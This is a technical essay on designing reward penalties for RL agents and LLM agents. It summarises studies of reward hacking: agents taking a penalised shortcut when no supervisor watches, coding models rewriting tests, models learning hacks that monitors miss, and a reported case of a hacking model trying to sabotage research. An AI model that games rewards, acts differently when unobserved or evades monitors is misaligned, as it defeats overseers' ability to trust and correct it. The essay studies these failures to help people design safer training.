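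Real experimenters can't send an agent from any state to any other, so Amin and Singh also tried mazes in which they could only add or remove walls. One cell of a 10-by-10 grid had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The best result from a single maze was off by more than 5 in at least one cell. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.97 with the better of two random selection methods and 0.27 when they chose each maze to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible. Choosing mazes this way took only 16 rounds to match what random selection achieved in 25.

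The environments also have to differ in a way that helps determine the reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that choose partly at random, with better actions more likely. The exact probabilities then reveal how much better one action is than another. One environment leaves an unknown number for each state. Adding a second determines the reward up to a constant if and only if a matrix built from the two environments' dynamics and discount factors has rank $2n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of states. Two versions of a 100-state grid with different amounts of random movement met this condition.

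If part of the environment changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of environments can fully determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues demonstrate this with a grid where wind pushes the agent around. After they had observed agents under four wind patterns, further patterns added no information. The inferred reward still differed from the true one, but it produced the best policy under a new wind pattern. More generally, they prove that a reward inferred from two environments is safe to use in a third exactly when observing an agent in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward.

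A single penalty is easier to infer than a whole reward, because only one number is unknown. If the agent always takes the best route, each environment shows whether the agent's penalty weight is above or below the threshold there. At $d = 1$, crossing takes 7 steps, so a detour of $L$ steps has a threshold of $L - 7$. An agent that takes an 11-step detour but refuses a 13-step one has a weight between 4 and 6. If each environment halves the remaining range, six can locate a weight between 0 and 64 to within 1. Environments with a threshold of zero don't narrow the range.

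Kleine Buening and colleagues choose the next environment by how much a wrong belief about the reward could cost. For each available environment $T$, they find the policy $\pi$ with the smallest expected regret under the current belief, and then pick the environment where even this policy has the most regret:

$$\max_{T}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V_R^*(T) - V_R^\pi(T)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a candidate reward and $V_R^*(T)$ is the best possible return under it. In one example, a person walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. Watching the same maze repeatedly would reveal only one goal. Three mazes chosen this way revealed all three goals and most of the lava.

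For a penalty equally likely to be 0 or 5, this method chooses a delay of 1.5, which puts the threshold at 2.5, halfway between the candidates. If the regret is zero in every available environment, the designer doesn't need to know the exact weight, because the average of the candidate rewards already produces a best policy in all of them.

### Building an environment for each penalty

For each penalty, the designer should build at least one training or test environment with a threshold weight above zero. The way to do this depends on why the penalty is redundant in the current environment:

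| Why the penalty is redundant | Change to the environment | Example | Threshold before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hit wastes time | Make the obstacle lighter | Delay falls from 6 to 1 | 0 → 3 |
| A crash ends the episode | Make crashes less likely | Risk falls from 10% to 2%, with a goal reward of 100 | 0 → 100 |
| A filter prevents hits | Switch the filter off | A hit becomes possible, with a delay of 1 | None → 3 |
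| The clear route is shorter | Block or lengthen it | Clear route grows from 10 to 15 steps, against 12 past an obstacle that causes no delay | 0 → 3 |

The threshold also has to be below the penalty weight. Otherwise the best policy commits the unsafe act with or without the penalty, and the environment can't reveal the difference. For a penalty of 5, a threshold near 2 or 3 suits a removal test, since the wrong route then scores clearly lower under either reward. A second environment with a threshold just below 5 can show whether the penalty is as heavy as the designer intended.

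With the environment built, the designer can work through these steps:

1. Decide what the agent should do there. If hitting the obstacle would be acceptable, the penalty is too heavy or unnecessary.
2. Train with and without the penalty, including the new environment in training, and compare the unsafe events there.
3. If the system will use a frozen policy, keep enough of these environments in the final training set to affect what it learns. In two of the three maze experiments, ordinary training needed about 10%.
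4. Make sure the agent can observe the relevant difference, such as the weight of the obstacle. If it can't, it has to learn one behaviour that is acceptable in all the environments.
5. Hold back some variants for testing, with different layouts and delays.

If a reward has several penalties, each one needs a training environment in which it matters. It helps if each environment contains only some of the hazards, as in the study by Ratner and colleagues. If two penalties can replace each other, as they did for the ship-steering agent, the designer should also test each with the other switched off.

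## Penalties in the training of language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that act through tools, such as a command line or a telephone. The task might be to fix a bug or settle a billing dispute, and the reward often depends only on whether the task succeeds. A forbidden action, such as deleting a database or calling a customer who has asked not to be called, corresponds to the obstacle in the earlier examples. The environment cost is now a lower chance of completing the task.

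Suppose success is worth 1 and an agent that follows the rules settles 60% of disputes. If skipping an authentication step raises this to 75%, the penalty must exceed 0.15 per violation to make following the rules the better policy. If the bank hangs up on anyone who skips the step, a violation fails the task, so the best policies follow the rules without a penalty.

The software might instead block the call and return an error message. A robot that hits a box loses time, which usually lowers its reward. But an agent rewarded only for the outcome gets the same reward whether or not it tries the blocked call, unless the attempt makes it run out of steps.

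### Penalising the steps and rewarding the result

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies rules that don't decide whether the task succeeds, such as reading a file before changing it or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Li and Shi train with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and makes those with above-average reward more likely. An outcome reward alone can't teach such rules this way. Suppose eight attempts all succeed and four of them break a rule. With only the outcome reward, every attempt scores 1 and the agent learns nothing. With a penalty of 0.5, the attempts that break a rule score 0.5 against an average of 0.75, so they become less likely.

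In the full method, a program checks every action against the rules. It penalises each action that breaks a rule and credits each one that meets a requirement. The method scales these penalties and credits separately from the outcome reward, so that neither dominates the other. Training also includes a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. The full method brought violations close to zero and kept success high. Li and Shi also trained a small model on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with a penalty for destructive commands. The averages over five training runs were:

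| Measure | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in success is within the variation between runs, and the agent didn't become safer by doing less. But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment gives little evidence about an agent skilled enough to benefit from a forbidden shortcut. Li and Shi call testing a more capable model an important next step.

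A penalty can't replace the task reward. Li and Shi trained a larger model to prove theorems with a reward that consisted only of a penalty for each proof step that caused an error. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, and adding a credit to the penalty prevented this in only one run in three. With the penalty alone, the return $T - wU$ in the notation used earlier becomes $-wU$. An agent that attempts nothing then has a return of 0, and no other policy can do better at any weight. A failed proof step isn't unsafe, so these results are evidence about how the reward works, not about safety as such.

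Some rules penalize behavior that the task reward already discourages. In a benchmark of airline customer service, an agent has to look up a reservation to change it correctly, so an agent that skips the lookup already tends to fail the task. Training with such rules did no better on average than training with the outcome reward alone. General rules unrelated to the task's reward did harm, because the agent learned to avoid violations by not making the tool calls it needed.

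Losing all task reward may still teach an agent nothing. Li and Shi built a task in which writing to a protected file silently does nothing unless the agent has first read an access file and requested permission. Skipping these steps always fails the task, so the best policies include them even without a penalty. Yet every method that relied on reward alone ended with zero success, because the agent never tried reading the access file. After a single demonstration, it succeeded on every held-out test. A penalty for skipping the steps would probably not have helped, since every attempt would have incurred it equally.

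### Fading the penalty out

Li and Shi say that the designer can safely fade out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably complies. One reason to do so is that, on a chain of file-editing tasks, leaving these terms on pushed the agent toward overlong, excessively compliant episodes. But for the rule-following tasks, they compare partial versions of the method with the full method, which doesn't isolate the effect of fading. They test compliance on new instances of the same tasks and report no test in a changed environment.

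The fading therefore doesn't show that the penalty is redundant for the best policies. Once the penalty has faded, the reward again depends only on the outcome, and Li and Shi report that breaking rules often raises apparent success. The agent may keep complying because GRPO no longer changes its policy. If all eight attempts succeed, their rewards are equal, so GRPO has no reward differences from which to compute an update.

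Harder tasks could restart learning. Suppose the agent fails some of them, and skipping authentication raises its success rate from 60% to 75%. Attempts that skip the step then score above average more often, so further training on the outcome reward makes them more likely, and that reward includes no penalty to counter this. Freezing the policy prevents this change, though the agent may still break rules in situations it hasn't encountered.

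A designer who fades out a penalty should keep the rule-checking program running to count violations after the penalty stops affecting the reward. They should also restore the penalty before training the agent on new tasks. If the full penalty makes the agent too cautious, a smaller weight that is still above the threshold may fix this without removing the protection.

### Removal tests on language models

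Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, ran a removal test on a model that answers questions about images. The model uses no tools, but the test shows how hard it can be to delete only the safety part of a reward. A second model judges each answer's usefulness $u$ and risk $h$, both from 0 to 5, and the answer earns

$$R = u\,\gamma^h,$$

with $\gamma = 0.35$. Each additional point of risk therefore removes 65% of the reward. The complete reward also has terms for the output format and for the quality of a caption that the model writes before answering. Deleting the answer term changed the results as follows, in percentage points:

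| How the system answers in the test | Safety | Visual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | −5.31 | −1.66 |
| After writing a caption | −6.49 | −1.32 |
| A separate text-only model answers from the caption | −1.81 | −1.03 |

The drop is smallest when another model writes the answer, as one would expect. Across repeated training runs of the complete system, safety for answers after a caption had a standard deviation of 1.14 points halfway through training. Chance variation of that size could explain a drop of 1.81, but not easily one of 6.49.

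The deleted term rewards usefulness as well as safety, so the test doesn't show what the risk part adds. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would delete only that part, because the reward would then be $u$ regardless of risk. Ma and colleagues instead tried 0.2 and 0.5. At an early checkpoint with captions, the heavier discount (0.2) raised safety by 1.68 points and the lighter one (0.5) lowered it by 1.45. Both changes are in the expected direction but not much larger than the spread between runs.

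They chose a discount over a subtracted penalty so that the model would not gain by refusing everything. An answer with $u = 3$ and $h = 4$ scores −1 under $u - h$, less than a useless refusal, which scores 0. Under the discount, the same answer scores about 0.05, slightly more than the refusal. When they trained with a subtracted penalty, safety after a caption rose by a further 5.13 points, but usefulness fell and the model refused more often. On one safety benchmark, the refusal rate rose from 55.2% to 63.4%.

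Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, attempted a fuller set of removal tests on an agent that answers questions by searching. Its reward combines correctness, a credit for grounding answers in evidence, and penalties for costly or redundant searches. Only some of the tests reached a result:

| Change | Status | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything except correctness | Counted as done; stopped near step 600 | Training collapsed, with excessive tool calls |
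| Pay the other terms even for wrong answers | Completed | Survived, but performed worse |
| Give the other terms a fixed weight | Completed | Worst of the completed structural tests |
| Switch off a method that stabilises training | Completed | Survived, but progress was erratic |
| Delete the grounding credit | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Credit appears essential |
| Delete the search-cost penalty | Paused near step 250 | No conclusion |
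| Delete the redundancy penalty | Queued | None |

Verma attributes the excessive tool calls to the missing efficiency penalty. This is plausible because an extra search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, so little else in the environment discourages it. But the only run that showed this behaviour was trained with all the additional reward terms removed at once. Verma paused the test that would isolate the effect of the search penalty.

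Verma's solution to another problem would be dangerous for a safety penalty. When the terms were simply added together, the agent's reward rose to about 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because it could earn credit for good habits without answering correctly. Verma therefore multiplied all the additional terms by a gate that depends on correctness $c$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$R = c + c\,\sigma(c)\,A,$$

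where $A$ is the sum of the credits and penalties and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For a fully correct answer, the gate is 0.73. For a completely wrong one, it is 0, which removes the penalties along with the credits. An agent that wiped a disk and failed its task would lose nothing for wiping the disk. SafeCap's discount has a similar gap, because an answer with no usefulness earns 0 at any level of risk. A penalty for a forbidden action should apply whether or not the task succeeds, as it does in Li and Shi's method.

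### Agents whose reward leaves out the penalty

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid environments from 2017. Some of these environments have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

In the Absent Supervisor environment, the shorter route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The observed reward includes this penalty only in episodes where a supervisor is present, whereas the hidden reward always includes it. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, received an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39. Three other models showed similar gaps.

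Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the agents kept taking the shortcut when unobserved. Two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters ended with an observed reward near 25 and a hidden reward near 10, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. By these rounded figures, the gap is about 15 points at both sizes.

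In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. The trained agents stepped on and off a single arrow instead. Several interventions failed to change the behaviour in one or both of these environments:

- Larger models still used the exploits.
- An algorithm that gave credit to individual steps made no difference in Absent Supervisor.
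- Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut there.
- Showing the agent its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to a lack of exploration, since a competent model finds a rewarding strategy at once and stops looking. Their results suggest that the reward is also at fault. They estimate the highest possible observed reward in Absent Supervisor at about 40, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached it, so more exploration could not have improved its score. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut is the best policy for the written reward, and none of the interventions restored the missing penalty.

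In Boat Race, the observed reward hardly distinguished going round the track from stepping back and forth. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, while a much larger model that completed laps without training received an observed reward of 24.07 and a hidden reward of 48.42.

A third environment, Island Navigation, does seem to show a failure of exploration. The agent loses 1 point per step and has to reach a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode. Most of the trained models walked into the water, which stopped the step losses, and never learned how much reward the goal gave. One run of the largest model found the goal and earned nearly the maximum reward. Hao's robot arm may have had the same exploration problem when collisions ended the episode.

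### Removing an exploit, penalising it or filtering it out

A coding agent often earns its reward by passing tests, which it can sometimes do by rewriting them. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw to earn reward without doing the task. Developers can remove the exploit from the environment, penalise the attempts they detect, or discard those attempts from the training data.

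These treatments affect GRPO differently. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four pass by rewriting the tests, two pass by solving the problem, and two try honestly and fail. Each pass receives a reward of 1.

| Treatment | Reward for a hack | Group average | Direct effect on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.75 | More likely |
| Discard the hacks | – | 0.50 | None |
| Penalty of 1 for each hack | 0 | 0.25 | Less likely |
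| Make hacks fail | 0 | 0.25 | Less likely |

When the environment makes a hack fail, the agent uses up its attempt and earns nothing. A penalty that cancels the hack's reward produces the same rewards if the detector catches every hack. If the detector misses half of them, hacks and honest attempts both earn an average of 0.50, and the penalty no longer discourages hacking. Filtering out detected hacks also depends on the detector, but it is weaker than a penalty because discarding an attempt doesn't train the agent away from the hack.

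A study by the AI company Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research found a large practical difference between removing exploits and filtering. thezvi quotes its abstract and discusses the results in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers gave a model information about reward hacks and trained it on Anthropic's real coding environments. When it learned to hack, it also began to behave badly in other ways, including trying to sabotage the research itself. Further safety training on ordinary conversations fixed its behaviour in conversations but not in tasks with tools.

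Removing the examples of hacking from the training data did not help, which thezvi attributes to other evidence left in the data. The harm was reduced by making sure that no hack worked, and it was roughly halved when hacks failed half the time. In another remedy, the researchers left the reward and the exploit unchanged but told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The broader misbehaviour largely disappeared, even though the model still hacked. Deleting a penalty may therefore be riskier for a language model than for a robot arm, because the effects can spread beyond the penalised act.

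A filter also needs a signal other than the reward the agent exploits. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, had a model generate worked examples of arithmetic puzzles and kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the kept examples had passed by cheating. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to hack. Several of the others also learned to hack when they imitated the kept examples before reinforcement learning, and one hacked in 96% of its final tests.

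In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalizing reward hacks with removing the exploit. They trained a small model on programming problems where it could overwrite the test function, with ten runs per condition. When a monitor penalized the hacks it detected, most runs still learned hacks that the monitors systematically missed, and they solved far fewer problems than runs without the loophole.

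A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors did better. Wong and colleagues calculate that with this monitor a hack earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, because the model could solve around 35% of the problems. Harder problems would lower the average reward for an honest attempt and could make the same penalty too small. Wong and colleagues also found that adding easier problems reduced hacking, much as a shorter detour lowers the threshold weight.

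Removing every exploit takes a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during training, even though the environments had been audited beforehand. One public environment contained the correct solution in its version history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an adversarial search that found many exploits the team had not seen in training and its existing clean-up did not cover. A penalty for known hacks can be redundant in a cleaned environment and become necessary when developers add a new environment.

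*IQuest-Q1* (2026) deletes leaked solutions, blocks forbidden tool calls, and excludes confirmed hacks from training. Like a robot trained with a safety filter, an agent trained with these calls blocked may still make them in a system that doesn't block them.

How a developer removes an exploit also affects what the agent learns. If the agent can't edit the tests, it can't learn to leave them alone, just as a robot trained on maps without lava can't learn to avoid it. If the agent can edit the tests but the developer grades its work with an untouched copy, editing wastes effort, and the agent can learn not to do it. But if the agent were retrained with a grader that used the edited tests, it would have the same incentive to hack as before, unless the reward included a penalty.
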